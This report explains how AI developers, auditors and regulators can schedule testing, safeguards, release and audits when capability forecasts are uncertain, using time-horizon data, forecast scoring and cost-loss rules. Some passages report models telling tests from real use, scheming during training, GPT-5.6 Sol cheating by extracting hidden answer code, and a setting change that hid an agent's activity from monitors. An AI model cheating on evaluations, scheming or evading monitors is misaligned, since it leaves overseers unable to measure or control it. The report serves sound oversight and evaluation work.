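# How to schedule AI release and audit decisions when capability forecasts are uncertain

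## The decisions to be scheduled and why their timing is hard

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability so far. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, over weeks or months of computation. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. From time to time, a frontier developer finishes a model that can do things no earlier model could. Most of the new abilities are useful, but a few are dangerous. Companies' published safety policies most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

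Somebody has to decide when to test a model, whether to keep training it, who may use it and when outsiders should audit it. These decisions must be scheduled in advance because tests, safeguards and audits take time to arrange, and a developer commits staff and money months before it has a finished model to test. Until then it relies on forecasts, which are poor. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that the speed of change has left the people who manage AI risks without a stable scientific consensus.

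### Measuring capability

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in order to inform a decision about its training, use or release. For instance, testers might have a model attack a mock company network and see how far it breaks in. The result only helps with a decision if someone has already set a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. An example could be the ability to guide a person with basic training in biology through making a known pathogen. METR found thresholds of this kind in nine of the twelve company policies it surveyed.

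A developer that discovers a model has already crossed a capability threshold has no time left to prepare. The developer therefore sets a lower line, called the alert level, to leave time to act before a model reaches the threshold. The distance between the two is the safety margin, which company documents often call a safety buffer.

One common scale for setting such lines is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon finishes about half of the jobs that would take a skilled person two hours, and generally does better on shorter jobs and worse on longer ones. Suppose a developer sets its capability threshold at 16 hours and its alert level at 10 hours. The safety margin is then six hours of task length. Whether that is a lot depends on how quickly models' time horizons grow.

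Effective compute is a rough measure of scale that adjusts training computation for improvements in algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the computation, a run using that method has twice the effective compute of an earlier run on the same chips for the same number of weeks. Effective compute is useful for planning because developers can estimate it before a run begins, which they cannot do for the resulting model's abilities.

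Even a good test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, and the model may be capable of more. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

### Training, release and audit

The developer's executives decide whether a training run starts, continues or stops. At the start they have test results from earlier models, the planned effective compute and perhaps some small trial runs. They can't test the new model before it is trained, so they base the decision on a capability forecast, meaning a dated or probabilistic statement of when models will reach a given ability (for example, "a one-in-five chance that a model finished by June passes the threshold").

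The evidence improves once the training run is under way. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators can test these while training continues, without delaying the release. Some evidence may be easier to find at this stage than later. The paper cites work on scheming by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A scheming model appears to follow its instructions while covertly pursuing another goal. Signs of scheming can grow during training and then disappear from view, so tests of the final model alone would miss them.

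A developer can reverse a pause in training fairly easily. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It restarted the large run on August 28, though it wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Continuing to train is harder to reverse, because locking away or deleting a model works only if nobody has already copied its weights. In the March 2025 edition of its survey, METR therefore treats further training as hazardous when a model is gaining worrying abilities and the developer cannot yet protect its weights from theft.

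The developer also decides on release, though a government may set conditions. By this point the developer can have test results for the finished model, and it may have assembled a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given activity is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the use of safety cases to safety-critical industries. In a safety case for an AI model, the developer might claim that no novice could use the model to make a pathogen, and support the claim with test scores, trials with real novices and evidence that the model's filters hold under attack. However, METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on what level of risk counts as acceptable.

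A developer must choose how to release a model as well as when, and that choice determines how much of the release it can later undo. It may keep the model for its own staff, open it to a few vetted customers, sell access to everyone through its own servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Charnock and colleagues observe that a model intended only for internal use may receive no external testing if only a planned public release prompts the tests.

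As long as the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off access, or substitute a weaker model and restore the stronger one once its safeguards are ready. These steps cannot undo what a user has already done with the model, but they can stop the next attempt. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot withdraw or replace downloaded copies, whatever it later learns about the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) arranges the forms of release on a scale from closed to open and associates irreversibility with the open-weight end.

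Holding back a model's weights does not keep its abilities scarce forever, though. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, a figure that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* repeats. If that is about right, a cautious release decision delays wider access by months, and it matters how people use that time.

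In an audit, an outside party examines whether a developer's claims and practices hold up. In an embedded assessment, the evaluators work inside the developer, with access like that of employees. Charnock and colleagues describe one in which a METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR found, among other things, that changing a single software setting relabelled an agent's activity and hid it from the monitors entirely.

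In practice, the developer being audited has much of the control over an audit's date, though a regulator or the auditors could in principle choose it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Outsiders also have less evidence than the developer when they ask for an audit, because the audit is how they would get that evidence.

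An audit can be repeated, but the decision to hold or skip one can't be fully reversed. An auditor who has learned a trade secret cannot forget it, and a later audit cannot fully replace a skipped one because the systems will have changed by then. Systems can change quickly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

### How a review starts

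Any of these reviews, whether a round of tests or a visit by auditors, can start in three ways. It can follow a fixed schedule, regardless of events. It can start in response to a trigger, which is a stated event or measurement, such as a serious incident or a score above the alert level, that prompts a review or another response whenever it occurs. Or someone can decide when to start it.

Charnock and colleagues compare these ways of timing audits. Set dates avoid arguments over whether another review is due, but they may miss the moment when one is most needed, and they give a developer time to tidy up beforehand. Triggers allow scarce evaluators to be used when the risk has changed, provided that the parties have defined the event clearly and the developer reports it. Audits at the developer's discretion, such as METR's visit to Anthropic, are the easiest to set up, but they let a company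 invite scrutiny when it expects a good result. Evaluators can instead choose the timing themselves and arrive unannounced.

A testing schedule also needs an evaluation interval, the longest gap allowed between two full rounds of capability evaluation. Developers can set it in months or in growth of effective compute, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, checks for either. A developer that tests at every doubling of effective compute will test about as often as one that tests every three months in a year when compute grows slowly, but much more often in a year when it grows fast.

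Another part of a commitment is its default, which is what happens if a review is late, missing or inconclusive. Two developers may both promise to test before release, but if the tests overrun, one releases on the planned date and the other waits. Their promises differ only in the default, which determines the decision whenever the evidence is limited.

### From January to October

This hypothetical example uses the thresholds above, an alert level of 10 hours and a capability threshold of 16 hours. In January, the developer's best model has a 50% time horizon of four hours. The developer expects horizons to double every six months, so it forecasts eight hours for its next model. Because that is below the alert level, the developer sees no reason to start work on new safeguards, but horizons are actually doubling every three months.

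| Month | What happens | What the developer has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| January | It plans the run and expects a horizon of eight hours | Forecast |
| February to June | The run proceeds and ends | Forecast, plus checkpoint tests if anyone runs them |
| July | Tests put the finished model at 16 hours | Measurement |
| August to October | Staff build safeguards, which takes three months | Measurement, with the lead time now running |
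| End of October | Release with safeguards becomes possible | Measurement, plus tests of the safeguards |

Lead time is how long it takes to put a response in place after deciding on it. Because the lead time here is three months, a wrong forecast leads to either a late release or an unsafe one. The developer had hoped to release at the start of August. It can now either wait until the end of October, keeping a finished and dangerous model on its servers, or release without the safeguards.

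To have the safeguards ready by August 1, the developer would have had to start work on May 1, when the training run had two months to go and the July tests had not begun. Not starting then would have amounted to betting that the model would turn out harmless. In general, the latest day to start work on a safeguard is the release date minus the lead time. If that day falls before the test results arrive, the developer has to rely on a forecast to decide whether to start, even if no one has written the forecast down.

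Testing more often, with checkpoint tests in the spring, would have helped but might not have been enough, because the developer had sized its safety margin using the same mistaken forecast. If ability grows smoothly, a model improving at the forecast pace takes about four months to get from the alert level of 10 hours to 16 hours, which is longer than the three-month lead time. At the true pace it takes about two months, so even a developer that caught the crossing of the alert level on the day it happened would not have had time to finish the job.

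Starting early regardless of the forecast can also waste effort. If the January forecast had been right, staff who began work on safeguards in May would have spent three months protecting a model that did not need them, and the safeguards might have addressed the wrong danger. Bengio and colleagues call this general problem the "evidence dilemma": policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

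The July result is also less certain than the table suggests. A full month of testing is generous. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators' access before release ranges from none, or less than a week, to more than 20 business days. Tests also don't always produce a number. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on an upcoming model named Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies in 2025 similarly could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons, and chose to release them with additional safeguards. In the illustration, an inconclusive July result would leave the developer with its default.

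A developer can delay a model's release until after the July tests, but it must decide in January whether to train the model, and it must start work on the safeguards before the test results are in. Can developers, auditors and regulators still schedule these decisions around evaluation results? If their forecasts are bad, what must they change: how often they test, how wide a margin they keep, how early they start to prepare, or what happens by default when they are uncertain?

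## Measuring how far capability forecasts can be trusted

The developer in the January example forecast a time horizon of eight hours for July and measured 16. An error of eight hours, or a factor of two, is hard to use in a schedule because the scheduled work takes months. At the forecast's rate of one doubling every six months, the time horizon would have reached 16 hours the following January, so the model arrived six months early.

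The same conversion works for any ability that grows by doubling:

months early = forecast doubling time in months × log₂(measured horizon ÷ forecast horizon)

The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so a horizon four times as long as forecast gives a result of 2. A negative result means the ability arrived later than forecast. The sign is worth keeping because the danger comes from abilities that arrive early.

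When a forecast gets the pace of progress wrong, its dates become less accurate the further ahead it reaches. In the same example, the developer expected to pass its 10-hour alert level at the end of August but passed it at the end of April, four months early. At the 16-hour threshold, the error was six months.

That developer misjudged only the pace of progress, which is a trend error. It could also have made a measurement error, where the score is wrong because the test was noisy or the model cheated. Or it could have made a link error, where the score is right but is a poor guide to the danger the threshold was meant to catch. Each error can put a forecast off by months, and more testing does little to reduce a link error.

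### The pace of progress

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the growth of time horizons on an enlarged set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The estimated doubling time was 196 days for a trend line starting in 2019, 131 days for one starting in 2023, and 89 days for one starting in 2024.

Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold at 160 hours, roughly a month of one person's working time, and its best model stands at 12 hours, 3.7 doublings below the threshold. The developer has about 11 months if the doubling time is 89 days, 16 months if it is 131 days and 24 months if it is 196 days. One organisation published all three doubling times in one table, so the 13-month gap between the shortest and longest estimates exists even without any dispute over the measurements.

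The forecast is still uncertain after choosing one starting year. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, so the 16 months could be anywhere from 13 to 20. METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure, which is where a cautious planner would most want one.

The pace of progress can also change after a forecast is made. In November 2026, METR reported on an 11-week investigation of AI research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A planner who extended the old rate by one year in October 2025 would have underestimated progress by about 11 months' worth at that rate, with a range of six to 22 months.

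Outsiders had less chance of noticing the acceleration because Anthropic had not released several of the models behind it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that there was a single jump and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. A regulator who extrapolates from released models may therefore estimate the trend less accurately than the developer it regulates.

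### Noise in the score

METR computes a time horizon from about 230 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model attempts each task several times. As METR (2026) explained in a technical note in March, it then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

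For the strongest models, very few tasks constrain this curve, and none is longer than 30 hours. In January, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The intervals are therefore wide. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings. The interval for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, or 2.7 doublings, which is eight months of progress at the 89-day pace and 17 months at the 196-day pace.

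The next table repeats the 160-hour threshold illustration, using the two ends of the Opus 4.6 interval as alternative starting points.

| Where the best model really stands | Months to 160 hours, doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 14 | 21 | 32 |
| 12 hours | 11 | 16 | 24 |
| 66 hours | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The corner cells combine extreme values, so the range of four to 32 months is not a confidence interval. Still, a developer whose safeguards take a year to build is already late in four of the nine cells, while in the top right cell it could wait 20 months before starting.

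METR's March note also lists the sources of the noise. This table converts the sizes it gives into months, which are illustrative calculations.

| Source of error | Effect on recent models' 50% time horizon | Months at 89-day doubling | Months at 196-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the suite | Often a factor of two either way | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| Leaving out tasks that are public (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 2.2 | 4.7 |
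| Choice of curve | Up to 35% lower | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Errors in the human task times | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0 to 60% possible | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Fitting mistake, corrected in March 2026 | Up to 20% lower | 0.9 | 2.1 |

The corrected mistake was a penalty in the fitting procedure that made every curve slightly too shallow, which pushed the 50% point outwards for strong models. It got attention because it was a plain error, but it shifted forecasts by only a month or two. The choice of tasks matters far more, and careful statistics can't fix that.

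Better results on short tasks can also lower a model's estimated horizon. As an experiment, METR's analyst changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and without them it dropped more steeply.

Most of the alternatives METR tried lower the estimates for the newest models but generally keep them within the published intervals. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that nobody could yet say whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. The Anthropic figures came seven months later and use a different index, so they make a real acceleration more likely, but they don't make the horizon estimates more reliable.

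### When the model cheats

In June 2026, cheating became a more serious problem for the test than noise. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

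Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or more than 13 months even at the fastest of METR's doubling rates. METR called none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-run trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

That was probably a sensible judgement, but it should worry anyone who schedules by forecast. The evaluators used the trend to interpret a measurement that was supposed to correct it, so a break in the trend would have been harder to see.

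METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If a developer's policy set a threshold of 160 hours, those tasks could not reliably show whether a model had crossed it.

### When the test changes

When models saturate a test, evaluators build a harder one, which can change the estimates for models already tested. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These revisions steepened the trend since 2023, shortening the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131.

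*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how well the public record supports dated forecasts. Fabricio Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the data could not support it. He collected benchmark results and later corrections for 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 with open weights, and froze the collection on August 12, 2026.

Forecasters often relate training compute to ability and then project compute forward, which requires figures for both on the same systems. Costa found a compute estimate for 43 of the 62 systems in his sample and a METR time horizon for 26, but both for only seven. The overlap is small because the METR horizons in his sample cover only closed models, whose developers mostly do not disclose compute. Anyone who fits a line to those seven points also assumes that developers who disclose compute are typical of those who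 do not.

Costa then compared the two versions of METR's suite on seven models that had scores on both. On a logarithmic scale, he got a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that one doubling on the old version corresponds to one doubling on the new. If models develop exactly as predicted, a forecast of 3.7 doublings on the old version therefore corresponds to about 4.5 on the new one. At a pace of one doubling every 89 days, switching tests alone accounts for a difference of a little over two months.

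The record also relies heavily on one source. Of the 71 quantitative results that Costa counted as substantive, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. Those 52 results share tasks and fitting methods, so a flaw in either affects them all, and they are not independent checks on one another.

Costa's audit is a single-author preprint, and its percentages describe a sample he selected, not every model released. With seven shared models, the comparison of the two suites could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. He estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take around 31 shared models. He also saw only public evidence, so a developer with its own compute records and test results could do better. The objection to treating the seven-point join as a law does not depend on any of these limitations.

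The test has since changed again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next capability update, published on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks should raise the test's ceiling, but a forecast written against Time Horizon 1.1 now has to be converted before anyone can score it.

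### From the score to the danger

Even if a measured time horizon of 12 hours is exactly right, a developer still has to decide what it implies about, for example, the automation of AI research. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, while much real work is neither self-contained nor gradable by computer. According to METR's tracker, time horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably differ by several orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is 3.3 doublings, which take about ten months if the horizon doubles every 89 days and about 21 months if it doubles every 196 days. A horizon measured on software tasks may provide very little information about capabilities relevant to biological weapons.

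OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of the gap for research work. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents independently completed 46% of the real internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests a 50% time horizon of about three hours or a little less for OpenAI's own work. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, four months earlier, was 11.3 hours. As an illustration, the difference of nearly two doublings amounts to about six months of progress at the 89-day pace and a year at the 196-day pace. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times itself, and success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

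*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argues that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. His claim about the level is well supported, but the growth rate is less clear. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, which is better than they had done on tasks half as long in March. By that comparison, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Naam looks at the length of task completed 80% of the time, which grew much more slowly from June to October. Which measure matters depends on the danger. Someone who needs a single successful break-in can tolerate a model that fails half the time, while a company automating its research probably cannot.

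The score can also understate the danger. In March 2026, Cotra judged that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, such as writing a compiler. METR found that Anthropic's progress was running at about twice its former pace while people were still directing the research. METR thinks most of the acceleration came from AI working largely as an assistant. A threshold triggered only when a model could do a month of research alone would have missed this speedup. Thezvi quotes Cotra as saying Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

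So the link error for AI research went in both directions within one year. The models were worse at independent work than their time horizons suggested, but AI was still speeding up research substantially. A developer can reduce this kind of error only by measuring something closer to the danger, such as research output with and without AI help.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

One way to judge a forecasting method is to backtest it, which means making a forecast as of an earlier date, using only what people knew then, and comparing it with what happened. In March 2025, for example, METR had measured a doubling time of about seven months for AI time horizons, and a leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. Extending that trend in a straight line gives a time horizon of 12 hours in April 2027. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 reached that level in February 2026,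 14 months early. The model was six months early at the low end of METR's interval and 31 months early at the high end.

Cotra's forecast shows how quickly a careful estimate can become outdated. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She had already raised her median to allow for faster recent growth. Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, she called these figures much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. Her new guess is at least two doublings above her old median. With a doubling time of 89 days, that is about six months of growth, on a forecast that looked less than a year ahead.

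Whether her first forecast was right may depend on how cheating is counted, which she had not specified. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been the best model at the end of the year, METR's standard treatment of cheating would have put the result at 11.3 hours, below her 20th percentile. Either of the other treatments would have put it above her 80th.

Other forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described rapid progress towards superhuman AI. That August, a commenter in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread started by tdo (2025), noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% by the end of the month on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was about 75%. It had been about 64% when the scenario came out. At that rate, closing the ten-point gap would take another three or four months.

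Another commenter took the scenario's fastest curve to predict a four-hour horizon at 80% reliability for the end of 2025. METR's March 2026 figures imply about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. That is 1.8 doublings short, or five to eight months of progress at the two faster paces. These are forum comments, not a formal grading, but the numbers are easy to check.

Yet thezvi estimates that the speed-up of AI research is several months ahead of the same scenario. He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. A forecaster can evidently overestimate how fast test scores will rise and underestimate how fast their consequences will follow, so a planner can't correct a forecast just by labelling the forecaster an "optimist" or "sceptic".

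Forecasts of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, are less helpful. Most have not resolved, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review by the research organisation RAND, says that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration. It reports that forecasts have mostly moved towards earlier dates, though individual forecasters sometimes move theirs later. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two rounds a year apart, so at least one of the two medians must be wrong by more than six years. Rewording the question while keeping the definition the same can shift the answer by ten to 15 years, which makes these forecasts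 too imprecise to base a release schedule on.

### Scoring probabilities

Many of the forecasts a developer needs are probabilities, such as a 20% chance that the next model passes the alert level. One outcome cannot prove such a forecast right or wrong, but a series of outcomes can. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

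The Brier score, which began in weather forecasting, measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a developer forecasts a 20% chance on ten occasions that a model will pass the alert level, and it does so on four of them. The squared error is 0.8² = 0.64 for each of those four forecasts and 0.2² = 0.04 for each of the other six. The average is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 the developer would have scored by always forecasting 50%. Forecasting 40% every time would have scored 0.24, so poor calibration added 0.04 to the developer's score.

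The Brier score is a proper score, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. If the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p. Scoring by the absolute error instead of the squared error would remove this property. With a true chance of 40%, a forecaster would then average 0.48 by reporting 40% but only 0.40 by reporting zero, so a company that used this score would reward its forecasters for understating the risk.

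Ten forecasts are a small sample, though. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events a 20% chance, four or more will still happen about 12% of the time. That figure assumes the outcomes are independent, but forecasts that extend the same trend line tend to fail together. A developer that finishes a few major models a year will need years to establish its calibration at a lead time of 12 months. It can measure its calibration at short lead times sooner by also forecasting test results for checkpoints and smaller models.

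### Keeping a forecast log

A developer, or an auditor later, can use a log of the forecasts to see how far ahead they can be trusted. Much of what goes into the log comes from Costa's list of what a defensible forecast should report.

1. Write the question so that a stranger could settle it. Name the ability and the threshold, the version of the test, the tools and computing budget the model gets, and the date. State how to count cheating.
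2. Match the dates to real lead times. If safeguards take three months to build and better security takes 12, forecast three and 12 months ahead.
3. Record a median and an 80% range as well as the probability of crossing the line, with the evidence and the doubling time used.
4. Never overwrite an entry. A new view gets a new line with its own date.
5. When the result arrives, record it with its interval. If the interval straddles the threshold, score the forecast both ways and say so.
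6. Convert each miss to months, with its sign, and note whether the trend, the measurement or the link was at fault.
7. Group the entries by lead time before averaging. For each group, compute the Brier score, count how often the result fell inside the 80% range, and list the largest early miss.
8. When the test changes, run the old and new versions on the same models, chosen from across the range of ability, before retiring the old one.

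In the January example, the log might show a forecast made six months ahead that gave a 10% chance of reaching the 10-hour alert level by July. The model reached that level, so the entry scores 0.81, and it did so six months earlier than forecast. If the developer had tested a checkpoint in April, found a horizon of eight hours and shortened its assumed doubling time to four months, it would have forecast about 13.5 hours for July. If it had also raised the chance of reaching the alert level to 80%, the second entry would score 0.04, with a timing error of one month.

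Averaging the two entries would hide the difference that matters for the schedule. Work that takes three months could have relied on the April forecast, but work that takes six had only the January one. The largest early miss at each lead time is also the natural starting point for setting a safety margin. Averaging it with the late misses would make the forecasts look safer than they were.

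## Acting now or waiting for the next forecast: methods from weather, flood defence and vaccines

A developer that knows how reliable its capability forecasts are must still choose whether to act on the current one or wait for the next. Officials who evacuate coasts, choose influenza vaccines or plan sea walls face the same choice, and meteorologists worked out the basic arithmetic for it long ago.

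### The cost-loss rule

Suppose for now that there is only one forecast. Protection costs C, whether or not the danger arrives. Going without protection costs nothing if the danger stays away, and L if it comes. If the danger has probability p, going without costs pL on average, so protection is cheaper on average when

p > C ÷ L

For example, if protection costs 20 and the loss would be 100, the break-even probability is 20%. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, credits the rule to Thompson (1952). *Predictability and economic value* traces the underlying model to Ångström (1922).

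Anyone who follows the rule will often protect against a danger that never comes. In this example, protecting is the right choice at a forecast of 25%, even though the danger will not come three times out of four. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that a developer was wrong to prepare just because the danger never appeared. The auditor would have to show that the probability was below C/L when the developer decided.

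### What waiting is worth

Another forecast is usually coming, but protection may become more expensive or impossible before it arrives. Murphy and Ye published a time-dependent version of the cost-loss problem in 1990. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) explains a version with two forecasts, using the example of an event planned for Saturday. The organiser can cancel cheaply on Thursday or at a higher cost on Friday, but loses the most if bad weather stops the event on the day. On Thursday, the organiser has to weigh the saving from cancelling early against the benefit of seeing Friday's forecast first.

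The numbers in this example are illustrative. The loss is 100 and its current probability is 25%, so the average loss from never acting would be 25. Acting now costs 20, and acting after the next forecast costs 30. The table compares a sharp next forecast, which will be either 70% or 10%, with a vague one, which will be either 30% or 20%.

| | Sharp: 70% or 10% | Vague: 30% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
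| Chance that the next forecast is the higher one | 25% | 50% |
| Cost if it is the higher one | 30 (act) | 30 (act or not) |
| Average cost if it is the lower one | 10 (don't act) | 20 (don't act) |
| Average cost of waiting | 15 | 25 |
| Cost of acting now | 20 | 20 |

The chances in the first row follow from the current forecast of 25%. A well-calibrated forecaster's possible next forecasts must average to the current one, because otherwise the forecaster should already have changed it.

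With the sharp forecast, the planner should wait, at an average cost of 15. With the vague one, the planner should act now, at a cost of 20. Waiting would cost 25, the same as never acting, because neither possible forecast would make late action better than doing nothing.

Poor forecasts are a good reason to wait only if they are about to improve. If the next one will be just as poor, the planner learns little by waiting, and the price of protection still goes up. Suppose the forecast in this example is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount. Waiting is then worthwhile only if that amount is more than 15 percentage points.

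This reverses when early action is not worth its cost. If acting now cost 28, it would be worse than waiting even for the vague forecast. Nor would acting now be worth the original cost of 20 if the probability were only 15%. Early action can also guard against the wrong danger. If the safeguards a developer builds today have a one-in-three chance of being useless, their average cost is 20 plus a third of 25, or about 28, and waiting again costs less.

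The choice also depends on whether the planner can undo early action. Suppose the planner could reverse it after a low forecast and recover 18 of the 20. Acting now, and reversing if the sharp forecast was 10%, would cost 14 on average, slightly less than waiting. A developer can therefore justify pausing training on weaker evidence than it would need to cancel a model permanently.

### Estimating how much the next forecast will teach

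The planner in the table knew what the next forecast could be. Real planners have to estimate it, and Jewson and colleagues show that two probabilities are enough:

average cost of waiting = q × (cost of acting late) + (1 − q) × r × L

Here q is the chance that the next forecast will be bad enough to act on, and r is the chance that the danger will come if that forecast is not bad enough. For the sharp forecast, q is 25% and r is 10%, so the result is again 15.

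To find q and r, the planner needs to know how far the forecast is likely to move. If forecasts are well calibrated, the answer comes from their past errors:

variance of the change = variance of the earlier forecast's errors − variance of the later forecast's errors

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, a common measure of spread. The drop in error variance from the earlier forecast to the later one equals the variance of the change between them. In the Stockholm temperature forecasts that Jewson and colleagues used, the errors had a standard deviation of 4.21 degrees at 108 hours' notice and 3.79 degrees at 36 hours, so the change between the two forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 1.84 degrees. A planner who waited three days for the later forecast learned fairly little, although either forecast could easily be four degrees out.

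A developer with a forecast log can do the same calculation in doublings of the time horizon. This example keeps the costs of 20, 30 and 100 and the 25% chance. It assumes that forecast errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve and that today's forecast has a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings.

| Standard deviation of the next forecast's errors | Average cost of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
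| 1.4 doublings | About 22 | Act now, for 20 |
| 1.3 doublings | About 20 | Close to even |
| 0.5 doublings | About 11 | Wait |

So waiting can be worthwhile even if the next forecast isn't good, but the developer has to know that it will be better than the current one. A standard deviation estimated from ten logged errors at each lead time is uncertain by about a quarter in either direction. Ten errors are therefore too few to distinguish a standard deviation of 1.3 from one of 1.5, but they could show that checkpoint tests cut it to 0.5, which would be worth waiting for.

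The formula also helps to spot a forecaster who revises their forecasts without improving them. If the numbers swing widely from month to month while the errors stay as large as before, the swings are noise and the forecasts are poorly calibrated, so waiting for the next update is not worth much.

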